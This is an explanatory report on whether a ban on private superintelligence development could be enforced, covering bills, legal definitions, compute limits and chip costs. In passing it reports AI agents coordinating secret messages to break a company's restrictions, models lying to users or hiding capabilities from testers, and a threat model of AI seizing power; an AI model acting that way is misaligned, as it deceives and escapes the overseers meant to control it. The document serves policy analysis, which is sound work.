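# Can a ban on private development of superintelligence be enforced?

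## What a ban would forbid and what enforcing it means

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that would substantially exceed humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It remains hypothetical, but several of the largest AI companies say they mean to build it, and since 2025 scientists, campaigners and members of the US Congress have proposed forbidding anyone to do so. Most of the debate over these proposals is about whether superintelligence is dangerous enough to ban. Whether a government could enforce a ban is a separate question. Enforcement would be harder because programs are easy to copy and ordinary computers are everywhere. But the most advanced models are still made in buildings full of very expensive specialised chips that draw as much power as a town, which would help a government enforce a ban.

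### How a model comes to exist

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could equal human reasoning, is usually ranked one step below superintelligence. AI might move from one to the other quickly. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) warn that once AI can do AI research by itself, each generation may help to build the next and reach far beyond human ability within months or a few years. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants development halted, and they would stop progress before anyone builds an AGI capable of automating that research. On their view, a ban that took effect only when a superintelligent system appeared would come too late, so it has to cover weaker systems.

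Engineers train a modern AI model rather than writing it line by line. They set up a very large mathematical function full of adjustable numbers, called weights, and feed it data. A training program compares each output with the desired one, adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The result is a file of hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers, and even its makers cannot tell from reading them why the model behaves as it does. Running the finished model to get answers is called inference. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model or change it by training it further. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

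Engineers measure the computation used to train a model in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An NVIDIA H100, an AI chip that cost roughly $30,000 in 2025, performs about 989 trillion operations a second at its rated peak. At that speed, one H100 would need about 128 years to train DeepSeek-R1, and a thousand would need 47 days. Real training runs reach perhaps half the rated speed, which would double both times.

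Nearly every plan for a ban starts with chips because frontier training needs thousands of them, and they are costly, specialised and made by few firms. But the same chips also run finished models, so an inspector who finds a working data centre must still determine whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. Researchers also keep finding methods that reduce the computation needed for a given ability, so a training run that is too small to worry about one year may be large enough to matter the next.

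### Who the private builders are

Private development means building AI without state direction, whether by individuals, volunteer groups or companies. A person working alone may have a desktop machine, some rented chips and no colleagues who might report the project. A volunteer group, like those that write free software, can pool skills, money and computers across several countries, and may have no office, payroll or director for a court to summon. A company has capital, data centres and hundreds of specialists, as well as shareholders, electricity bills and a registered address. Companies are by far the most capable builders and the easiest to inspect, but a measure that works on them may do nothing to the others. The threat of dissolution, for instance, can deter a company but has little effect on a dozen people who never incorporated.

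A government could forbid only private developers from building superintelligence and keep the work for its own laboratories, or it could accept a rule that binds everyone, including states. A state monopoly might address worries about criminals or the power of a few companies. It would not address the worry that nobody knows how to control such a system, since the state's own system could also go wrong. Scher and colleagues share this second worry, pointing out that regulators do not know how to align advanced AI with human values any better than companies do. They also argue for binding all countries because developers elsewhere would otherwise catch up. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years before the next developer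 did.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill now before Congress, says that "no person or entity" may develop or deploy superintelligent AI. It does not specify whether a federal laboratory counts as an entity. However, the bill would have a new federal agency supervise the destruction of any superintelligence and would make a worldwide ban the aim of US foreign policy. Neither provision fits well with a government programme to build superintelligence.

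A universal ban and a private-only ban require much of the same enforcement, because each state must police its own residents under either one. A universal ban also requires rival states that do not trust each other to inspect one another. A private-only ban avoids that problem but lets a state programme continue. The programme's trained staff may leave, someone may steal its weights, and its existence makes it harder to convince others that the technology is too dangerous to develop.

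### From an open letter to a bill

The idea of a ban reached a wide public on 22 October 2025, when the nonprofit Future of Life Institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its backers included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, and the former White House adviser Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The one-sentence statement calls for a prohibition that would last until there is broad scientific agreement that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support for it. Tens of thousands of people signed it, according to Scher and colleagues. A statement that short could attract people who agree on little else, but it didn't specify who would enforce the prohibition, against whom, or with what powers.

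Scher and colleagues tried to fill that gap the following month with a draft treaty. Under their plan, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs, locate and monitor AI chips, and restrict research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the rules harder to verify. People could still use existing AI for ordinary purposes. Scher and colleagues accept that the world would forgo useful AI capabilities, that inspections might leak secrets, and that industry would lose money. They also accept that the agreement could open some paths to authoritarian rule, though they think fewer than the present course. They judged the plan technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but conceded that the political will did not exist. Immediate adoption mattered because they expected better methods and the spread of hardware to weaken any such scheme,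 and both have continued in the year since they wrote.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed a ban in the United States. Sanders's office announced the bill on 3 September in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and the two lawmakers unveiled the text on 23 September. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI below it until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Violators could face prison. According to the Associated Press report in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, but it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Roll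 Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) noted that President Trump was telling the United Nations at the time that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

The bill, now numbered S. 5493, appears to have had neither a hearing nor a vote. Its sponsors have been preparing for the next Congress instead. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that Casar spoke in November of a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs better AI, and that he thought some Republicans might support it. In September, Stan's *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026) described a similar plan by Representative Ro Khanna of California to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist.

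Sanders declared AI a national emergency in a Senate speech on 2 December, the date Curi (2026) had given in advance in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency on Senate floor*. The declaration has no legal force, since only the president can make a legally binding one. S. 5493 lapses when the present Congress ends, so Sanders will have to reintroduce it. When he tries again in January, he will have a Senate majority behind him, as Gioino (2026) pointed out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, but Trump will still be able to veto the bill.

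### Two meanings of one word

US government documents can confuse readers following this debate, because on 29 September 2026, six days after Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains that the order borrows the existing statutory definition of AI, which includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by humans. The new term therefore covers the same systems as the old one, including spam filters.

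The order left existing legal definitions in place for the time being (Dickey, *AI by any other name*), but it gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). Usage has since been inconsistent. Giella found "artificial intelligence" and "super intelligence" side by side on federal websites, and California's governor has told his state's agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". The Department of Energy now makes awards to advance "Super Intelligence" for science, but it does not mean the superintelligence that senators propose to outlaw. Proposals for a ban use the word in its older sense, for AI that far surpasses people.

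### What would count as success

A ban is enforceable to the extent that its enforcers can prevent, detect and stop violations without imposing burdens that society won't accept. The definition includes these burdens because a state that confiscated every computer would stop nearly all AI development, but few people would call that a workable law.

Laws against burglary and tax fraud are useful even though people break them every day, because they reduce the number of offences and each offence does limited harm. Supporters of a superintelligence ban think they cannot accept any violations. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, gives the reason in its title. Scher and colleagues build on that argument, writing that humanity could probably survive most disasters AI might cause, including wars and engineered diseases, but that a superintelligence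 with its own aims could permanently take power from humans, leaving them no second chance.

This standard is demanding. Suppose that 100 groups try to build a superintelligence, that each has the means to succeed, and that enforcement has a 99 percent chance of stopping each one. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. By comparison, a police force that prevented 99 percent of burglaries would be exceptionally effective. To reduce the overall risk to 1 percent, enforcement could fail only about once in 10,000 attempts. With five capable groups instead of 100, the original 99 percent success rate would leave a risk of about 5 percent. These numbers are invented and real attempts would not be independent, but the example shows that the number of groups able to break the ban matters as much as the quality of enforcement.

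The standard is somewhat less harsh than it looks. Scher and colleagues deliberately set their limit on training low, so a person who exceeded it would most likely produce an ordinary model rather than a superintelligence. A ban could survive many such breaches if the enforcer caught the dangerous ones before they were complete. Nobody knows how wide that safety margin is, as Scher and colleagues admit, and better methods will narrow it. They also want to postpone superintelligence only until someone can build it safely, so a ban that delayed it by ten years and then failed would still have had some value if researchers had used the time well.

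Some critics reject the premise. Trump treats AI as a race that "whoever wins" wins outright, which makes coming second the disaster. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the Sanders–Casar bill would punish systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. If the law should wait for harm, then an illegal model should be judged by the damage it does, like other offences, and the law could tolerate some violations, as it usually does. Others accept the danger but doubt the remedy. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach".

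Expert opinion does not settle the matter. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 percent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most put the odds lower, and even a 10 percent risk is far from the certainty in the book's title. Scher and colleagues reply that 10 percent is enough, since nuclear regulators impose strict rules against accidents that are far less likely and would kill far fewer people. Sanders made a simpler version of this argument in his December speech, when he allowed that the fears might be misplaced but said that he would "rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*).

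People who disagree about how much harm superintelligence could do could also disagree about whether the same enforcement record is a success or a catastrophe. Someone who thinks that a single successful project could end human history will accept searches, secrecy and lost medical advances that would be absurd as a response to fraud. Someone who thinks the harm would be serious but limited will want a law that deters most large developers and imposes much smaller burdens, even if some others will evade it.

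Either way, an enforcer faces much the same work. It must define the offence clearly enough for builders to know when they are committing it and for courts to convict them. It must estimate how many people could commit it, since watching five companies is different from watching thousands of hobbyists. It must track AI chips and find undeclared sites. Because better methods reduce the need for chips, it must also decide what to do about research and about models already in circulation. Some people will try to build superintelligence anyway, and they must face serious penalties. Others will demand access to powerful AI, a few will claim a legal right to compute, and judges will have to weigh the ban against constitutional rights. The agencies in charge must stay competent and answerable to the public for as long as the ban lasts, which Scher and colleagues think could be decades.

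## Defining the offence

People can obey a prohibition only if they can find out beforehand what it covers. American courts strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it leaves police and prosecutors free to pick their targets. This rule, the void-for-vagueness doctrine, is based on the constitutional guarantee of due process. A vague ban on superintelligence could do harm before any court reviewed it, because cautious researchers would abandon harmless work and a company with good lawyers would argue that its system fell outside the wording.

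Lawmakers usually avoid vagueness by describing something that exists, as a machine-gun law can describe how a machine gun fires. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so drafters must guess what one could do, what signs would precede it or how much computation it would take. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a provision that relied on similar guesses. The provision lengthened sentences for people previously convicted of crimes posing "a serious potential risk" of injury. The Court found it too vague because judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and then estimate how risky it was.

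The doctrine still allows some imprecision. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), the Court allowed criminal prosecutions under antitrust law even though business people had to judge how much restraint of trade was too much. Courts also accept looser wording in business regulations that carry only civil penalties, and in offences where the prosecution must prove that the accused acted knowingly.

Three imaginary defendants help to compare the ways of drafting a ban. A hobbyist downloads an open-weight model with eight billion weights and fine-tunes it (trains it a little further) on her own documents. A start-up trains a new model and deliberately keeps it 10 percent below the legal limit. A researcher trains no large model but publishes a method that lets anyone reach a given ability with a tenth of the computation. The hobbyist is almost certainly harmless, and the researcher may do the most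 to bring superintelligence closer.

### Intent and attempt

Most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind as well as an act, and a ban could rely heavily on the state of mind. In *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, tsvibt (2024), a blogger who admits to knowing little about policy, suggested making it illegal to write an AGI, to conspire to write one, or to pay someone whose job description mentions making one. tsvibt doubted that fuzzy definitions would make such a ban unworkable. Courts regularly decide whether a killing is murder, which depends on what the killer intended and believed. Police would also act against a company that had hired nuclear engineers to blow up a city before it obtained any uranium.

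The law of attempt already works this way. Sanders and Casar would punish anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" their prohibitions. In federal courts, a person is generally guilty of an attempt if he intends to commit the crime and takes a substantial step towards it, even if he could never have succeeded. Someone who buys sugar believing it is cocaine has attempted to buy cocaine. By the same logic, the hobbyist could be guilty if she believed her desktop computer was about to produce a superintelligence. Under the Model Penal Code, which many states have drawn on, a judge may reduce the charge, or in extreme cases dismiss it, when the attempt was so unlikely to succeed that neither the act nor the person was dangerous.

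The start-up could protect itself by changing how it describes its work. Companies that have announced plans to build superintelligence have given prosecutors useful evidence, but after a ban they would describe the same work as a general scientific assistant. tsvibt anticipated this and thought the definition of AGI would have to cover such tools. The researcher does not intend to build anything. Helping someone else commit a crime is an offence only if the helper means to further the crime, and knowing that some unknown reader might misuse a paper would not normally be enough.

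An offence based on intent also does not cover accidents. Scher and colleagues compare their draft treaty with the international protocol on blinding lasers, which forbids weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, so someone who made such a laser by mistake would not breach it. They consider this unacceptable for superintelligence, since nobody knows at what point further progress would produce it.

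Still, a law against trying could slow the work. tsvibt argued that researchers like to publish and to feel that society approves of what they do, so many would stop even if they could easily evade the law. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post, *What could a policy banning AGI look like*, replied that outlawing the deliberate pursuit of AGI in one country is much easier than ensuring that nobody anywhere does the research. He gave the example of strong encryption software, which people sent abroad even when US export rules made it illegal.

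### Defining superintelligence by what it can do

The Sanders–Casar summary contains two definitions of superintelligence, and a system would need to meet only one. The first covers AI that shows, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", abilities that match or exceed those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The second covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

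The human-performance definition sets a much lower threshold than the usual meaning of superintelligence. It would include AGI, and it requires performance across only a broad range of tasks rather than nearly all of them. It also doesn't specify whether the comparison is with an average adult or with the best specialist in each field. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), OpenAI released its Astra model on 3 September, the day Sanders announced the bill, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If he was right, the definition already covered a commercial product on the day the bill was announced.

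The wording may have changed when the sponsors unveiled the bill itself three weeks later. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", and Roll Call also uses "exceeds". If the bill omits "match", the maker of a model that only equals people would have a defence. But a model that beat the average adult at a wide range of tasks might still qualify, and several existing models probably do.

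An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025), has a narrower definition that requires all three of the following characteristics. The AI must be able to operate effectively for long periods in pursuit of broad objectives, must match or exceed humans across "most domains or tasks", and must "potentially" be able to modify itself in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight". An advanced model that works alone for hours arguably has the first characteristic, and Brockman's remark would support a claim that Astra has the second. The third would be harder to prove or disprove, because "potentially" and "plausibly" make it a prediction.

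That looseness matters less in S. 2938 because the bill would not punish anyone for building a superintelligence. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in federal testing or pay at least $1 million a day. The bill uses its definition of superintelligence only to specify what the testers should look for. Sanders and Casar propose prison sentences, so their definition has to meet a much stricter standard.

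Katalina Hernandez, a corporate lawyer who works on AI regulation, objects to definitions based on catastrophe. Hernandez argues in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome* (2025) that a law banning AI that leads to human extinction could be applied only after extinction, when no one would be left to enforce it. The disempowerment definition partly avoids this problem, as does the MIRI draft agreement, which defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and successfully carry out the destruction of humanity. Both definitions concern what a system can do, so a developer could commit the offence before any harm occurred. But a prosecutor would still have to convince a jury that a particular program could overthrow a government, and no safe experiment could show that.

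Proving knowledge would be a further obstacle to conviction. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), a man said he did not know that his rifle, which had been altered, could fire automatically. The Supreme Court held that the government had to prove he knew about the features that made it a machine gun. The start-up could raise the same defence. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit AI by capability, but they concede that nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. A company might therefore break a capability law in good faith and find out only after the model was finished.

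Under the words "easily be modified", the hobbyist's downloaded model already counts as superintelligence if one short training run would give it a forbidden ability, even if she never does that run. The researcher is safe, since a published method is not an AI system.

### Looking for warning signs

Lawmakers could instead ban abilities that are likely to appear before superintelligence. According to Roll Call, the bill unveiled in September would also ban AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office had earlier mentioned the ability to subvert shutdown commands. Hernandez also wants a ban based on precursors, and gives autonomous self-copying, large-scale acquisition of resources and systematic deception as possible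 examples. Testers can check a finished model for each of these more easily than they can determine whether it could defeat humanity.

Today's models already show some of these traits. Scher and colleagues note that current models sometimes lie to their users despite their developers' best efforts. A chatbot that bluffs at poker also deceives a human, and a programming assistant that rewrites its own settings modifies its own functions. When Sanders's office announced the bill, it said that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI had reached the internet on their own, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. It also said that people had used AI to create new viruses. The office cited these incidents to show why a ban is necessary, but they also suggest that the ban would cover systems now in use. The magazine Reason likewise argues that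 existing AI, by the sponsors' own account, has the traits they want to outlaw.

Supporters could reply that the law should cover present systems if they are dangerous. That position is coherent, but it amounts to a ban on much of the current industry, and Casar has said the bill would not pause all AI systems.

Better drafting could remove some of the absurd cases. Hawley and Blumenthal define "scheming behavior" as deceiving the AI's designers or operators, for instance by hiding its true capabilities, so bluffing an opponent at poker would not count. But their definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" includes any behaviour contrary to an AI's instructions or programming, which could cover an ordinary software fault. A criminal law would need to specify the test, the pass mark and how hard the tester must try to draw out the ability, and even then the test might miss a model that hides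 its abilities well.

This approach is hard on the hobbyist, because fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards and she has no laboratory to check whether it has. The start-up can afford the tests, but it might train its model to score just below the pass mark. The researcher is again not covered, unless the new method is itself a way for models to modify themselves.

Sanders and Casar leave open a milder response than prosecution, because their proposed agency would "supervise the removal" of dangerous capabilities. A start-up that found a forbidden capability could report it and repair the model. Their summary also directs the agency to supervise the destruction of superintelligence, so the law would have to specify when a developer may repair a system instead of destroying it.

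### Counting computation

A limit on training computation avoids most of these arguments because developers can calculate roughly how many operations a run will take before they start it. Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, as an example of how a numerical limit can prevent disputes over wording. Their draft requires developers to count operations either in the format used or as converted to a standard 16-bit format, whichever gives the higher figure, so that they cannot halve their total by choosing a different number format.

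Advocates disagree widely about where to set the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the limits in four proposals: the MIRI draft agreement, a plan for a "pause button" by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The last column of the table shows how long 10,000 H100 chips would take to reach each limit at half their rated speed.

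| Proposal | Training forbidden above | Approval or licence needed above | Time on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 2.3 days |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | none specified | 23 days |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 6.4 years |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 6.4 years |

A limit of 10²⁴ would have forbidden models that people already use. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above it in mid-2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴. A limit of 10²⁵ would have allowed both. A limit of 10²⁷ would let a developer use about 250 times as much computation as DeepSeek-R1 took, though either proposal would require a licence.

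The two proposals with the highest limit on training also cap the speed of a computing facility. Miotti and colleagues would forbid speeds above 10¹⁹ operations a second, roughly that of 10,000 H100s, and Aguirre would allow speeds ten times as high. Running at full rated speed, a facility at the lower cap would need more than three years to reach the training limit of 10²⁷ operations, while one at Aguirre's cap would need about four months. Inspectors would therefore have much more time to discover a violation under the lower cap.

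The hobbyist is safe under all four proposals. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each weight and each token (fragment of text) that the model reads. If her documents contain ten million tokens, fine-tuning eight billion weights takes about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, roughly 1/20,000 of even the 10²² at which supervision begins in the MIRI draft. Scher and colleagues chose that threshold partly to spare hobbyists, since reaching it would take 16 H100s about a week. They set a separate limit of 10²³ for further training of models that predate the agreement. People could keep using large models they had already downloaded but could not make major changes to them.

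S. 2938 could be harsher on her, despite its much higher threshold. It defines a developer to include anyone who "substantially modifies" a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations for use in interstate or foreign commerce, however little computation they use themselves. If her downloaded model were that large and her changes counted as substantial, publishing the result without joining the federal testing programme could cost her $1 million a day.

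The start-up's obligations depend on which limit applies. At 10 percent below the MIRI limit, it trains with 9 × 10²³ operations and must first obtain approval. At 10 percent below the limit of Al Ramiah and colleagues, it uses more than twice the computation of DeepSeek-R1 and, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, needs no licence. It might also split one large run into several smaller ones. In the US, banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and splitting a deposit to avoid the report is a crime. A computation limit would need a similar rule. The word "circumvent" in the Sanders–Casar summary might provide one, but a court would have to decide whether it also covers a company that only stays below the limit.

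The main weakness of counting operations is that a better method can achieve more with the same number. With the researcher's new method, the start-up's 9 × 10²³ operations achieve what once took 9 × 10²⁴, yet neither the researcher nor the start-up has exceeded the limit. Computation limits can also forbid harmless work, such as training a large medical model, so Scher and colleagues allow exemptions for medicine, self-driving vehicles and safety tests.

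Authorities could lower the threshold as methods improve, but developers would then have less notice of what is illegal. The MIRI draft lets the head of its technical body change a threshold immediately if delay would create a security risk, and the change lasts 30 days unless the governing council extends it. A training run that was lawful when it began could therefore become unlawful the next day. Under S. 2938, by contrast, the energy secretary could replace the 10²⁶ definition only after Congress had enacted a resolution approving the change. That process would give developers ample warning, but it would also alert anyone hoping to exploit the old limit before it changed.

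### Presuming a forbidden aim

The MIRI draft adds a rule about purpose to its numerical limits. Any AI development that breaks the training limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". An accuser therefore does not have to prove what the developer wanted or what the model could do. The rule is clearly useful between governments, because a state caught running an enormous secret training project could not excuse it as medical research.

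A domestic criminal court would be more resistant to presuming intent. The prosecution must prove every element of a crime, and a judge may not order jurors to presume intent. Even when jurors are free to decide whether to infer it, the inference needs a sound factual basis. In *Leary v. United States* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned a drug conviction of the psychologist Timothy Leary because it relied on a presumption that anyone who possessed marijuana knew it had been illegally imported, when many people who possessed it did not know that. A presumption about training runs might fail for the same reason, since most people who exceeded a limit of 10²⁴ would probably be trying to make an ordinary commercial product.

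Congress could avoid the difficulty by making any unauthorised run an offence, whatever its purpose. Hernandez favours this kind of strict liability, which requires no proof of intent, and cites European fines for poor data security and US export controls as models. Export controls support only part of her case, since strict liability there applies to civil penalties and a criminal conviction requires a wilful violation. Courts are also reluctant to read strict liability into crimes that carry long prison sentences. A statute could make the unlicensed run a civil offence and reserve prison for people who knew they were over the limit.

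The presumption does not apply to the hobbyist. Fine-tuning counts as training under the MIRI draft, but hers is too small to need approval. The start-up avoids the presumption only if it submits its code and data, uses approved techniques and obtains written consent from American and Chinese inspectors. If it trained a weather model of the same size without seeking approval, the agreement would treat it as a builder of superintelligence. The presumption does not cover the researcher, because it applies only to breaches of the training limits. That case would fall under the agreement's separate restrictions on research.

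### Bright lines or deliberate ambiguity

Hernandez argues more broadly that a ban needs lines as clear as those in nuclear agreements. Nuclear negotiators set figures such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, rather than outlawing "whatever might end humanity". She thinks tsvibt's comparison with murder fails because society can survive a wrong verdict in a murder trial. Companies also exploit unclear rules, as multinationals do when they legally avoid most of a tax. She expected a ban to follow the European Union's AI Act, with fines that a large firm could treat as a business expense. The Sanders–Casar bill has since proposed prison for individuals and dissolution for companies instead, but it uses the kind of broad definition she warned against.

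In reply to her post, one LessWrong user pointed out that most proposals he had seen already used computation or chip limits. Hernandez conceded that her claim was too broad, saying she had mainly been thinking of campaigners' slogans, and agreed that a chip limit was at least workable. Another user said that a slogan need not include the legal details, since campaigners had called for an "assault weapons" ban and lawmakers had supplied the list of models, features and magazine sizes. A third argued that much of that list concerned a weapon's appearance, while more powerful hunting rifles stayed legal. Precise wording is of little use if it describes the wrong thing, and nobody yet knows which measurable features of an AI system make it dangerous.

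Some readers therefore preferred to start with an overly broad definition and narrow it as knowledge improved. One proposed treating every system as AGI unless its maker could show that it could never become dangerous. A critic answered that a similar definition of nuclear weapons would include a glass of tap water. But another reader noted that broad exclusions can be quite reliable, since nothing built to a 1925 design is a nuclear weapon. The MIRI draft contains a similar exclusion, which exempts training below 10²² operations.

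A lawyer in Tokyo made the most direct challenge by defending ambiguity. He said that Japan's tax authority publishes guidance but does not consider itself bound by it when a company exploits a loophole in bad faith, so companies stay further from the legal limit. Hernandez doubted that this would work without strict liability and worried that developers would move their riskiest projects abroad. The lawyer answered that any worldwide ban would need the power to pursue them there.

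In the United States, the vagueness doctrine prevents prosecutors from jailing people for violating only the spirit of a law. A licensing agency has more freedom. It could refuse permission for a training run on fairly general safety grounds, with a right of appeal, while the criminal law punished only people who knowingly went ahead without permission. Officials could then question a start-up that had stayed just below the prohibited level, without interfering with hobbyists. The scheme would not cover researchers who only publish papers, because publishing does not require a licence.

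## Estimating who could break the ban

The number of people who could break a ban depends on the type of breach. Training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations would violate the MIRI draft agreement, and dozens of models already exceed that level. No one can yet build a superintelligence. The number of people able to do either is likely to grow, because better methods keep reducing the computation needed for a given capability.

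### What a frontier model costs

The largest training runs have probably exceeded 10²⁶ operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Barnett (2026), one of the MIRI researchers who wrote the draft agreement, says in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 AI chips.

The table converts these quantities into approximate costs, assuming H100 chips that run at half their rated speed, draw 700 watts each, and cost $30,000 each to buy or $2 per hour to rent. Newer chips do more computation for the same money and electricity, so the figures show only the rough scale.

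| | Run at the MIRI limit (10²⁴ FLOP) | Run at today's frontier (10²⁶ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| H100s that would finish in 23 days | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Price of those chips | $30 million | $3 billion |
| Power for the chips alone | 0.7 megawatts | 70 megawatts |
| Cost of renting them instead | $1.1 million | $110 million |

Seventy megawatts is roughly what 58,000 American homes use on average, and cooling and networking need more. The rental figure for a frontier run understates the full cost because it covers only a single run that works the first time. A developer also pays for experiments, failed runs and the salaries of people who know what to try. Barnett describes the population of researchers who can meaningfully advance the frontier as relatively small. Only a few companies and governments can bring together the chips, the power and the staff.

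Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that governments can restrict access to advanced chips in a way that they cannot restrict data or ideas. For now, an authority would have only a few actors to monitor at the frontier.

Many more people could exceed the MIRI limit. Renting the chips would cost about $1 million, which thousands of companies, universities and rich individuals could afford. Many of them lack the skill to use the chips well, but training a bad model would still break the rule. Most of these violations would produce nothing dangerous, so an enforcer would need a way to tell which ones deserved attention.

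A group could also obtain a model by copying one that someone else trained. Barnett notes that a model that took 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, and that the weights of the largest open models, at about one terabyte, fit on a portable drive. If one group built a dangerous model and others copied it, the people to worry about would include everyone who could run it, not just those who could train one. Barnett would therefore concentrate on preventing the training, since no government could prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy.

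### Sixteen chips for four years

Scher and colleagues set their limit low because nobody knows how much computation superintelligence needs. It might take a thousand times as much as the largest run so far, or less than that run if someone finds a much better method. Present methods might also never produce it, however much computation they use. Any firm number of groups capable of building it is therefore a guess, but we can calculate what a group could do with a given set of chips.

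The MIRI draft would let people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, a collection that cost about $500,000 in 2025. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so at half their rated speed of 989 trillion operations a second, the 16 chips perform

16 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.5 × 31.6 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.5 × 10²³ operations a year.

A run of 10²⁴ operations would take them four years, and a run of 10²⁶ would take 400. If methods never improved, small groups would have almost no chance of matching the frontier, and an enforcer would have years to find anyone who tried to exceed the limit with a cluster this size.

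### How fast the cost falls

The computation used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and at that pace the runs would be about 3,000 times as large by 2030. Meanwhile, matching an existing model gets cheaper. A ban would stop the frontier from advancing, but the cost of reaching today's level might continue to fall.

Suppose that the computation needed for some ability shrinks by a factor of r each year. An ability that costs C₀ now will cost C₀/rᵗ after t years. Setting this equal to a lower cost, C₁, and solving for t gives

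t = ln(C₀/C₁) / ln(r),

where ln is the natural logarithm. A thousandfold fall would reduce a cluster of 100,000 chips to 100, and its price from $3 billion to $3 million. Barnett reports estimates of r that range from 3 to 60. At 3× a year, a thousandfold fall takes 6.3 years. At 60×, it takes 1.7 years, which is less time than legislatures often need to pass a law.

Other studies widen the range further. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2× to 6× a year, based on a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models directly, looking for later ones that match the abilities of earlier ones with less computation. Its estimates run from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of about 10×, but the paper calls the method "quite unreliable" because it has so few cases. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that very small training runs, of around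 10¹⁶ operations, may have become only 20 times more efficient over ten years, or 1.35× a year.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in computation | Time for a thousandfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, very small runs | 1.35× | 23 years |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2× to 6× | 10 to 3.9 years |
| Barnett | 3× to 60× | 6.3 to 1.7 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, median | 10× | 3 years |

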